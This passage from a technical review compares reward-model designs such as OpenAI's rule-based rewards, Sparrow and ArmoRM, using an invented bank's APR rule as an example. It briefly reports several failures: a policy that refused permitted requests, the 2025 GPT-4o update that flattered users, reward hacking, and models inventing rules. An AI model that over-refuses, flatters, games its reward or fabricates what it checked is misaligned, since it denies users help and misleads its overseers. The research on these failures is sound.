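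### Cutting the data to 518 answers

Mu and colleagues also tested a smaller set of human ratings. It covered 518 answers, the number researchers had labelled by hand for the rule-based method, spread evenly across types of request. These runs used smaller models than the human evaluation did.

| Safety data in training | Free of unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
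|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| 518 rated answers | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| All the ratings, after the repair | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Ratings made under older rules | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two columns for the first three rows. Under the printed headings, the full human data would have made the model less safe and less inclined to refuse, the opposite of what Mu and colleagues report in their text. They also say a later change reduced this model's over-refusals by 16 points, which matches the figures only in the order given here. The last row matches the text under the printed headings.

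With 518 answers, the model became more cautious, but it refused 28.5% of permitted requests, and almost none of its refusals had the required form. If each conversation kept its four answers, the reduced set held about 130 conversations, or about 14 for each of the nine categories in OpenAI's example policy. Mu and colleagues suggest that this was too few to teach the reward model the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. The style results are more revealing about strict rules, because a person can easily follow the instruction "Apologise briefly and don't judge", but the model learned it only from the full set of ratings.

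### Costs beyond the labels

Labels can be fairly cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) estimates that each human-labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them unpaid co-authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. At those prices, one pair for each of OpenAI's 6,700 conversations would cost $670 to $4,700. OpenAI's annotators did considerably more work per conversation, so the real cost was probably several times higher, but the first run did not fail because of the price of labels.

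Deciding which pairs to collect is harder. A rule needs examples from both sides of its boundary, and on each side it needs pairs in which the more helpful answer is right and pairs in which it is wrong. For the bank's APR rule, that means at least four kinds of pair:

- a loan question where the clearer answer states the APR
- a loan question where the clearer answer omits it
- a question about something else where the clearer answer recites an APR for no reason
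- a question about something else where only the less clear answer does so

If one kind of pair is missing, the reward model has to extrapolate from the others, as OpenAI's did for refusals of permitted requests. Twenty rules would need 80 kinds of pair, plus more for cases where two rules apply at once.

Labellers also need supervision. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of samples, followed by new instructions and clarifying examples whenever an audit exposed a gap. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. People could also disagree about which rule applied. Human labels agreed with an automatic labeller on 85% of the requests it classed as permitted.

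When a rule changes, the old comparisons still reward the old behaviour. In the last row of the table, a model trained on outdated safety ratings refused about a fifth of permitted requests, and none of its refusals were in the new style. If the law required the bank to state the total cost of a loan as well as the APR, every comparison in which the winning answer gave only the APR would have to be reviewed. Some would need new answers, because a labeller can't choose the compliant answer if neither complies.

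Errors also tend to be found late. OpenAI discovered the missing refusals only after training a policy. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons probably wouldn't have helped much, because a random sample of the same data would also have contained too few refusals. Someone would have had to think of the problem first and design a test for it.

### Sparrow's labels for each rule

One way to reduce this burden is to ask people directly whether a model has broken a rule. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) did this in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* for Sparrow, a dialogue model that can search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They gave each participant one rule, asked them to lead the model into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. Participants also compared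 answers for overall quality, which together with older data gave about 73,000 comparisons. A separate model learned the rules from the participants' verdicts, each labelled with the rule it concerned.

In a test on 538 dialogues, a classifier learned more from verdicts on specific rules than from general safety labels. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to judge whether a dialogue broke a given rule and another to judge only whether it was safe. The rule-by-rule classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 with half the training data, while the general one reached only 0.77 with all of it. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a dialogue with a violation above one without. People also agreed with each other more when judging specific rules than when judging harm in general, scoring 0.53 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

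Glaese and colleagues still had to collect 14,576 dialogues and about 27,500 ratings. The number of ratings per rule ranged from 284 for the rule against sexual aggression to 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. Examples of violations were much scarcer. Only 8% of the 1,022 ratings for the rule on legal advice, or about 80, recorded one. As training succeeds and the model breaks rules less often, people have to work longer to find each new violation.

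The finished model broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. This was a large improvement for most rules, but not for those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that these rules had too little data because the team limited the collection of upsetting material to protect participants. The rating counts only partly support this. Medical advice had 1,168 ratings, about the average, and sexual aggression had the fewest of any rule but isn't among the exceptions.

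They also suspect that many of the people who compared answers had never done the rule task and unknowingly chose answers that broke a rule. If so, the comparisons were teaching the policy to do what the rule verdicts penalised. This is supported by an experiment in which training on preferences alone made people like the answers much more but also increased the rate of violations.

### The case for better comparisons

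Comparisons may still be a suitable way to teach a rule. OpenAI fixed its worst failure by adding the right comparisons, and Liu and colleagues argue from much larger experiments that existing reward models are weak mainly because of their data. They trained the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million public ones.

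Liu and colleagues selected the pairs in two stages. In the first, people labelled a small set under a strict protocol. A language model wrote a note for each pair on what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and annotators could check facts with search engines and other models. The researchers then tested a reward model on the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool, and a group of language models labelled these, using human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

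The second stage was automated. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone and used it to filter tens of millions more pairs. The main filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage model or the language models.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best previous open model, which has 70 billion. An early version scored higher than that older model with only 290,000 curated pairs, whereas adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no gain. Training a policy against a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 38.2. An older reward model nearly seven times the size raised it only to 34.4.

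The quality of the annotation made a large difference. Human labels raised the reward model's average by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol. The final label still doesn't record a reason, but an annotator with written criteria and a way to check facts is less likely to choose an answer because it looks good.

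Some of the benchmarks do test strict rules. RewardBench v2's precise instruction following category tests whether a reward model can recognise which answer obeys a specific instruction in the prompt. Earlier Bradley-Terry models scored below 50 there, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, scored 55.3. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 66.2. This is a clear improvement, but the model still failed about a third of the time, and the score was its lowest in the benchmark's six categories. A model trained on the same pairs but built on Qwen3-8B instead of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 49.1, so the data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

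The Llama-based model did much better on safety, scoring 96.7 on the same benchmark. But ideas about what counts as harmful are widely shared and covered by many public datasets, which are unlikely to contain many examples of a particular bank's disclosure rules. The bank could use the same method, but it would have to produce its own pairs, and a search guided by errors finds only the kinds of errors that show up on the human-labelled set. If that set contained no unnecessary refusals of the kind OpenAI missed, the search would not target them.

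Liu and colleagues calculate that $50,000 would pay for 100,000 human-verified pairs at 50 cents each, which they expect to be enough for a strong general reward model. They measured improvement across broad benchmarks rather than rule by rule, so it is hard to know how much of that budget one new rule would need.

### What written criteria cost instead

Methods that grade answers against written criteria also depend on human work, but people do more of it before training starts. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for conversations about health, is a large example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that it covers 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, an average of 185 each. These criteria were meant for evaluating models, but training on criteria this specific would require similar expertise.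 Physicians' time costs far more than the 50 cents that Liu and colleagues budget for a comparison.

Once the criteria exist, grading answers against them can cost very little. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of a set of 402 prompts, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers for about $12 in total over 50 training steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, so the run required roughly 95,000 verdicts on individual criteria, at about a hundredth of a cent each. Liu and colleagues' cheapest human comparisons cost about 800 times as much, although a verdict on one criterion is a smaller judgement than a choice between two whole answers.

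The $12 bought at most a modest improvement. On 81 validation prompts, answers earned an average of 79.5% of the available credit, up from 75.6%, but Rao and Callison-Burch also used those prompts to pick the best checkpoint, which inflates the result. When they generated new answers and had a different model grade them, the gain was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. The $12 also doesn't cover the experts who curated the criteria, about 3,000 of them for the full set of prompts.

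HealthBench and Autorubric both used criteria written for particular prompts, which are expensive to write. The bank's APR rule is the same for every loan question, so the bank could write it once and change it by editing a sentence. It would still have to label some answers by hand, including answers to questions where no APR is needed, to check whether the grader applies the rule correctly.

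## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: graded statements added to a helpfulness score

OpenAI's rule-based rewards make written rules part of the reward. A grader answers a set of narrow questions about each response, and a weighted sum of the results is added to an ordinary helpfulness score. DeepMind and Anthropic had each used written rules in training in 2022, and OpenAI's researchers later tried to improve on their methods.

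### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues trained a classifier that reads a dialogue and the text of one rule, then estimates the probability that the model broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can handle all 23. The reward in reinforcement learning was mainly the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, each rescaled first because their ranges differ. Averaging gives each rule little weight, since a breach that the classifier is certain of lowers the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04 before rescaling.

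Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies to each message and showed the user the best. To rank them, Glaese and colleagues multiplied the two scores instead of adding them. The rule score was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. A reply certain to break a rule would score zero, but a reply with a 99% chance of breaking one rule and no chance of breaking the other 22 would keep 82% of its score, because the 23rd root of 0.01 is 0.82.

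Sparrow's classifier learned from thousands of human verdicts, whereas *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used no human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 broad principles, one of which is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A language model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of answers, using a random principle for each pair. The researchers trained a preference model on these 182,831 comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it for ordinary RLHF.

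At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting assistant was less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. When it was trained for too long, it became harsh or used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Mu and colleagues see two problems with using this approach for a detailed policy. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Converting principles into comparisons, and then comparisons into a reward model, can also lose information, as happened with the human ratings that taught OpenAI's first policy to refuse everything.

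The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier, simpler form of OpenAI's rule-based rewards. A GPT-4 classifier used a multiple-choice rubric to label each answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. GPT-4 received extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe. The 2024 method replaces the single multiple-choice question with many yes-or-no questions.

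### From a written policy to features

Mu and colleagues began with the kind of instructions they would give human annotators, such as "deduct 1 point for each undesirable refusal quality". They had observed that language models are better at narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy. They therefore split their policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" and "contains disallowed content".

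The grader gets a separate prompt for each proposition, with a description of the policy and a few worked examples. It may reply only "yes" or "no", but the method uses the probability of "yes", so a slightly preachy refusal might get 0.4 for "is judgmental". Mu and colleagues chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the request. For example, an answer must encourage the user to seek professional help if they talk about harming themselves, but shouldn't do so when firmly refusing to write malware. OpenAI uses three sets of rules, for firm refusals, gentle refusals and permitted requests, and a separate model decides which set applies. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes principles that are the same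 for every prompt from rubrics written for a particular one. OpenAI's rules fall in between, since they vary with the type of request but not with its details.

The rules sort answers into five classes:

- ideal
- acceptable, but with flaws in style
- unacceptable, though logical and free of disallowed content
- illogical
- disallowed

The method calculates each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling so that the five class probabilities add up to 1. If the grader assigned a probability of 90% to a refusal containing an apology, 95% to it stating an inability to help and 80% to it being non-judgmental, and no other propositions counted, the product for "ideal" would be 0.68 before rescaling.

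The class probabilities and the proposition probabilities together are the features, written φ. There are 20 for firm refusals, 23 for gentle ones and 18 for permitted requests. The total reward for an answer is

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

where R_rm is the score from the ordinary reward model and w_i is the weight on feature i.

Researchers used the 518 hand-labelled answers to test the grader. They marked whether each proposition was true of each answer, ran the grader on the same answers, studied its mistakes and rewrote its prompts. They often repeated this several times. Improving a prompt immediately improves the grader's later verdicts.

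### Fitting the weights

The weights come from a different dataset, which needs no human labels. For each of about 6,700 conversations, a helpful-only model wrote four answers to specification. If the request called for a firm refusal, the model might write a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one answer with the forbidden content. The grader and other filters checked each answer for the intended traits, and the model tried again if any were missing. The written policy then determines how the four answers rank. Mu and colleagues also used the ideal answers as examples for the model being trained to imitate before reinforcement learning.

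For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

This is a hinge loss. It is zero when a leads b by at least 1, and it rises linearly as the lead falls below 1. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling slightly as the gap widens. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the rules should enforce safety preferences without affecting the total more than needed, so that the helpfulness score can still guide qualities such as writing style.

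In a small example with invented numbers, the bank uses two propositions, "states the APR" with a weight of 3 and "promises approval" with a weight of −4, and leaves out the class features.

| Answer about a car loan | Helpfulness score | States the APR | Promises approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, follows both rules | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.65 |
| B: clear, omits the APR | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
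| C: friendly, promises approval | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

For A, the total is 1.0 + 3 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 3.65. C would come first and A last on helpfulness alone, but with the rules added, A leads B by 1.05 and C by 1.40, so neither pair has any loss. If the bank considers a false promise worse than a missing APR, B should also lead C by at least 1. It leads by only 0.35, which gives a loss of 0.65, so fitting makes the weight on promises more negative. The loss reaches zero at about −4.76, where the gap is 1.

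Fitting is quick because the reward model is already trained and the grader has produced its probabilities. Only about 20 weights remain to be set for each type of request, and the loss is convex in them, so the search can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Mu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, which take a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

Producing the features takes much more computing. If the grader judges each relevant proposition separately, grading four answers to each of 6,700 conversations requires nearly 390,000 judgments from a large model. Much of this grading was probably unnecessary, since about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights well.

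Before training a policy, a developer can test the combined reward by measuring how often it scores a flawed answer above the ideal one on held-out synthetic data. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for firm refusals, 0.5% for gentle refusals and 1.5% for permitted requests.

### What the trained policies did

In the human evaluation, researchers from the team judged answers to 283 permitted requests and 70 requests that called for a firm refusal, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

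| Training | Free of unsafe content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and raised unnecessary refusals by about one percentage point. Scores on four general benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, stayed close to those of the other two models. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals about equally, which is why the helpfulness-only model ranks above the one trained on human ratings. Someone who regards the safety rules as strict could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings.

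The same trade-off appeared on public prompts. OpenAI used its own propositions to grade answers to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The human-data model's answers were safe 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model. That is about one unsafe answer in 550 for human data and one in 25 for the rules. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier made by Meta, rated 98.8% of the human-data model's answers and 95.2% of the rule-trained model's answers safe, so by its ratings the rule-trained model failed about four times as often. The rule-trained model did better on 198 permitted requests that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" It answered 99.5% of them, compared with 95.5% for the human-data model.

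A model trained on better-balanced human comparisons might have refused less while remaining as safe.

### Correcting an existing reward model

The fit leaves the existing reward model's scores unchanged and finds weights that correct its ranking. Mu and colleagues tested this on two reward models that made policies refuse too often. In medium-sized runs, adding rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Safety fell from 99.3% to 96.2%, assuming the columns in the appendix are swapped, as they appear to be.

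Their other test used a reward model trained on outdated safety ratings. Over-refusals fell by about 10 points, safety improved slightly, and the share of firm refusals in the current style rose from zero to 75%. If the bank's disclosure rules changed, it could likewise add a proposition and refit the weights without changing its old comparisons, but it would still have to retrain the policy.

### How good the grader has to be

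Average accuracy on the hand-labelled answers rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest to 68%, 75% and then 94%. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4. Mu and colleagues tuned the prompts on these answers, so accuracy on new ones may be somewhat lower.

Accuracy on individual propositions improved unevenly as graders got larger. The second-smallest grader was right 94% of the time about whether an answer said it could not comply, but the next size up was right only 29% of the time. A developer who switches graders should therefore test each proposition again. The largest grader was most accurate at recognising threats, at 99.6%, and least accurate at deciding whether an answer was complete and accurate, at 82.9%. Of the 21 propositions, that last one is closest to a judgment of overall quality.

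Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but they refused more requests that they should have answered. With the smallest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for permitted requests, but in only 5% for those that called for a firm refusal.

The mix of training prompts still mattered. Training on more requests that called for refusal made the policy safer and more inclined to refuse. It answered requests about self-harm in a poor style until Mu and colleagues increased the share of such requests, even though the reward already included rules for them.

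### Helpfulness can still outweigh a rule

A sum lets one term compensate for another. In the bank's example, with the earlier weights of 3 and −4.76, the policy might find a new answer D that omits the APR but has a helpfulness score of 4.0. D's total would be 4.06, while A's is 3.61. Stating the APR adds at most 3 points, so a large enough advantage in helpfulness will always outweigh it.

The hinge loss penalizes wrong orderings only among the answers in the fitting data. During reinforcement learning, the policy may find answers that are more helpful than any in that data. As with the bonus M for complying, a weight guarantees the order only if it exceeds the largest possible difference in helpfulness scores, here with a margin for the grader's uncertainty. The usual reward model's scores have no fixed range, so this difference has no fixed limit. A developer could cap the helpfulness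 score, or keep adding new answers from the policy and refitting the weights.

Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, evenly spaced across the classes from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed, and the same weights multiplied by 10. The results give some idea of the trade-off in using stronger weights. With the larger weights, about 98.6% of answers were safe, but the model answered only 87.7% of permitted requests, again with the columns corrected. The fitted weights gave about 94% on both. The smaller hand-set weights hardly affected style, and only 2.9% of firm refusals took the ideal form, compared with 67.5% for the larger ones. Choosing the weights therefore partly means deciding which errors matter most, and the developer still has to make that decision when the weights are fitted.

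### Doubts about the evaluation and the scope

OpenAI's automated evaluation uses the same propositions as the reward, though it applies them to new prompts and converts the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts without the fitted weights. A policy that learned to exploit a mistake in the grader could therefore score well in both training and testing, a risk Mu and colleagues acknowledge. The human judgments and Llama Guard results are better evidence, and both support the main finding that the rules made the model safer than helpfulness training alone. They support it less precisely, since the human test had only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal.

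The method also depends on applying the right set of rules to each request, and OpenAI's automatic labels for requests did not always match human ones. If a request is mislabeled, even a perfect grader will reward the wrong kind of answer. The bank would face the same problem with an ambiguous question such as "What would a new kitchen cost me each month?", which may or may not be about a loan.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for subjective tasks such as essay writing, because the qualities of a good essay are difficult to state as simple propositions. They suggest using rules for requirements such as "Don't use slang" and leaving overall coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences. The bank could likewise write propositions for its disclosure rules and leave clarity to the reward model.

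### Use in production and later variants

OpenAI reports that it has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The policy in the paper is a simplified example that OpenAI does not apply to its products. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but this was the combined effect of several methods.

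A later incident shows how sensitive a model can be to the way its rewards are combined. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and reinforce their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines many reward signals and that their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The incident was not a test of rule-based rewards, but a new reward could weaken a rule in the same way if a developer added it without refitting the weights.

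*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5 on the safety of its answers rather than mainly on whether to refuse. The reward multiplies the safety grade by the helpfulness score instead of adding them.

Other rewards combine addition with multiplication, so that one failure can cancel the whole sum. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trains models that handle both images and text. Half of its reward is for correctly labelling the safety of the input and half is for behaving accordingly, but an answer in the wrong format gets nothing. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) explicitly follows the style of OpenAI's rules. It adds points for safety and for answering sensitive requests, subtracts 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule, and cancels the whole reward if the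 model invents a rule and pretends to have looked it up.

Inside the brackets, though, points gained on one measure can still make up for points lost on another. On a sensitive request, a safe answer earns 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for answering. If the two scores are independent, an unsafe answer outscores a safe refusal by 1.0 to 0.5.

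## ArmoRM and its successors: reward models with a separate score for each quality

A multi-attribute reward model produces all its scores in a single pass, whereas OpenAI's method asks a grader about each proposition separately. To train the model, people or language models first rate a large set of answers on several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. One shared network learns to predict each rating from the text, and a further step combines the predictions into a single reward. The separate scores let a developer check whether an answer got a high reward for being helpful or just for being long.

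### Ratings instead of choices

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of such ratings from the chip company NVIDIA. About 1,000 people in the US scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated each answer. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations, partly because raters disagreed.

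A network learns from these ratings by regression. If raters gave an answer the ratings s_1 to s_k, and the network predicts r_1 to r_k, the loss is the sum of the squared errors:

loss = Σ (r_i − s_i)²

Ratings preserve how far apart two answers are, while comparisons treat a pair rated 5 and 1 the same as a pair rated 3 and 2. Ratings also fix the zero point, which comparisons leave open. If the bank's raters gave a 1 to loan answers that state the APR and a 0 to those that omit it, a prediction near 1 would mean the same for a car loan as for a home loan, and the bank could use 0.5 as a pass mark.

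### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM from eight public datasets with about 585,000 examples. It predicts 19 ratings:

- five from the original *HelpSteer* (2023), which covers the same qualities as HelpSteer2 but had only about 200 raters
- five from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated qualities such as honesty and instruction following
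- five for computer code
- three for overall quality
- one yes-or-no label for safety

They rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Some of the 19 scores are near-duplicates, such as two for helpfulness, but they kept these separate because the raters had followed different instructions. Most examples have ratings from only one dataset, so the loss ignores the missing ratings.

The starting point was an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze it and trained only a linear layer on top to predict the ratings, a job that an ordinary processor can do. A small gating network then reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each score. The weights cannot be negative and always add up to 1. The final reward is

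R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r_i′(x, y)

where g_i(x) is the weight on score i for prompt x, and r_i′ is that score after a correction for length. The weights vary because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer, but hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The gating network learned them from about a million comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Weights that change with the question suit a rule that applies only to some questions. Suppose the bank has one score for stating the APR and one for clarity, and ignores length. For loan questions, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4. An answer that states the APR and has a clarity of 0.5 would get 0.80, while a clearer answer (0.9) that omits the APR would get 0.36. For questions about opening hours, the weights might be 0.05 and 0.95, and the second answer would score higher, at 0.86 to 0.53.

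But the gating network learns these weights from labellers' choices. If labellers often overlook a missing APR, the network will give the APR score a low weight, however accurate that score is.

### The correction for length

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would favour long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

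r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They choose each λ_i so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With λ = 0.3, for example, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 drops to 0.53. A shorter answer with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 drops only to 0.61, so it now ranks higher.

Even if scores have zero correlation with length across a dataset, they can still unfairly favor longer or shorter answers in individual comparisons. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs where the correct answer is sometimes more detailed and sometimes more concise than the wrong one. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM was right 82.5% of the time when the correct answer was more detailed, but only 50.1% when it was more concise, which is no better than guessing. A single-score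 Skywork model fell further, from 89.0% to 46.6%, so ArmoRM's length correction may have helped somewhat. The correction could also work against a rule that requires disclosing the APR, since stating it makes an answer longer.

### Where the benchmark scores stand

In 2024 ArmoRM led the open models on *RewardBench* (2024), which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network. Most of the gain was in reasoning and difficult chat. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the separate scores, because the gating network also learned from many comparisons, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version without that network. A 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 did slightly better, scoring 92.0 on the benchmark's four main categories, compared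 with 90.8 for ArmoRM.

Other models have since overtaken both. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech at 95.0 on the same benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which most prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones. INF Tech's model scores 76.5 on it, and the best model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, scores 84.1. Neither ArmoRM nor the HelpSteer2 models appear in the table of top models, where the lowest score is 72.5.

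The results on strict instructions matter more to the bank. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested ArmoRM on instructions that a program can check. ArmoRM's AUC was 0.573, so the model was only slightly better than chance at ranking answers that followed the instructions above answers that didn't, even though two of its 19 scores are for instruction following. QRM, a later model that predicts a range of values for each quality, scores 76.7 overall on RewardBench 2 but only 37.2 on precise instructions, where guessing would score 25.

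ArmoRM's scores also need rescaling before reinforcement learning. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measured average score gaps between better and worse answers of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training on a gap of 0.10 raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one by only 11%.

### Training on choices and ratings together

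ArmoRM learns its ratings and its weights in separate stages. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, train a single network on comparisons and ratings at the same time. The network turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers f(x, y). One linear layer, or head, converts the embedding into a preference score, and another converts it into attribute scores. The loss has a part for each:

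loss = −average of log σ(w_S · [f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l)]) + average of Σ (w_i · f(x, y) − s_i)²

Here w_S holds the weights of the preference head and w_i those of attribute i. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts, so a developer can combine a large set of comparisons with a small set of ratings.

Zhang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why each kind of data helps with the other. The first is that both heads depend on the same embedding, so every rating and every comparison gives information about the network that produces it. They measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Adding a related task increases this information, which reduces the variance of the estimates and, with enough data, the average error of both heads. Smaller errors in the scores also limit errors in the predicted preferences,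 because the logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4.

The second reason is a lower bound on the attribute scores:

average attribute score ≥ c · preference score − ε

The constant c depends on how closely the attributes and preferences are related, and ε covers the part of the attribute scores that preferences do not explain. If ε is small, a high preference score guarantees a reasonable average attribute score. Plentiful comparison data can therefore improve attribute scores that have little data of their own.

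The bound assumes that the attributes, taken together, rise with preference, but a single attribute can still fall. If labellers like helpful answers and overlook missing APRs, helpfulness and clarity could make the overall relationship positive even though the APR score falls as preference rises. The theorem would then guarantee a good average, but not that the answer states the APR.

### Tests outside the training distribution

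Zhang and colleagues tested the joint model on unfamiliar prompts, looking for reward hacking, where the policy's score rises but its answers don't improve. They trained reward models on 80,000 Skywork comparisons and on ratings from HelpSteer2, then trained policies on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback as a substitute for human judgment.

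With 2-billion-parameter models, the policy trained against the joint model kept improving by this standard, while a method that separates only length from quality did worse as training went on. By the attribute scores, answers from the policy trained against the plain Bradley-Terry model became longer and more complex but less helpful, correct and coherent. The joint model's own attribute head produced those scores, so they are suggestive but not independent evidence. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the plain model showed no clear reward hacking, though the joint model still did better.

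Two benchmarks also measured how well reward models performed on data unlike their training comparisons. All the models in this test had 2 billion parameters and were trained on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, and the joint model was also trained on HelpSteer2.

| Training comparisons | Reward model | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Joint | 77.4 | 73.0 |
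| 400,000 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Joint | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The joint model had the best score in three of the four tests. In the fourth, MT-Bench with 400,000 comparisons, an ensemble of three ordinary models did slightly better, at 73.7. On both benchmarks, the joint model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000, so adding the ratings helped more than using ten times as many comparisons.

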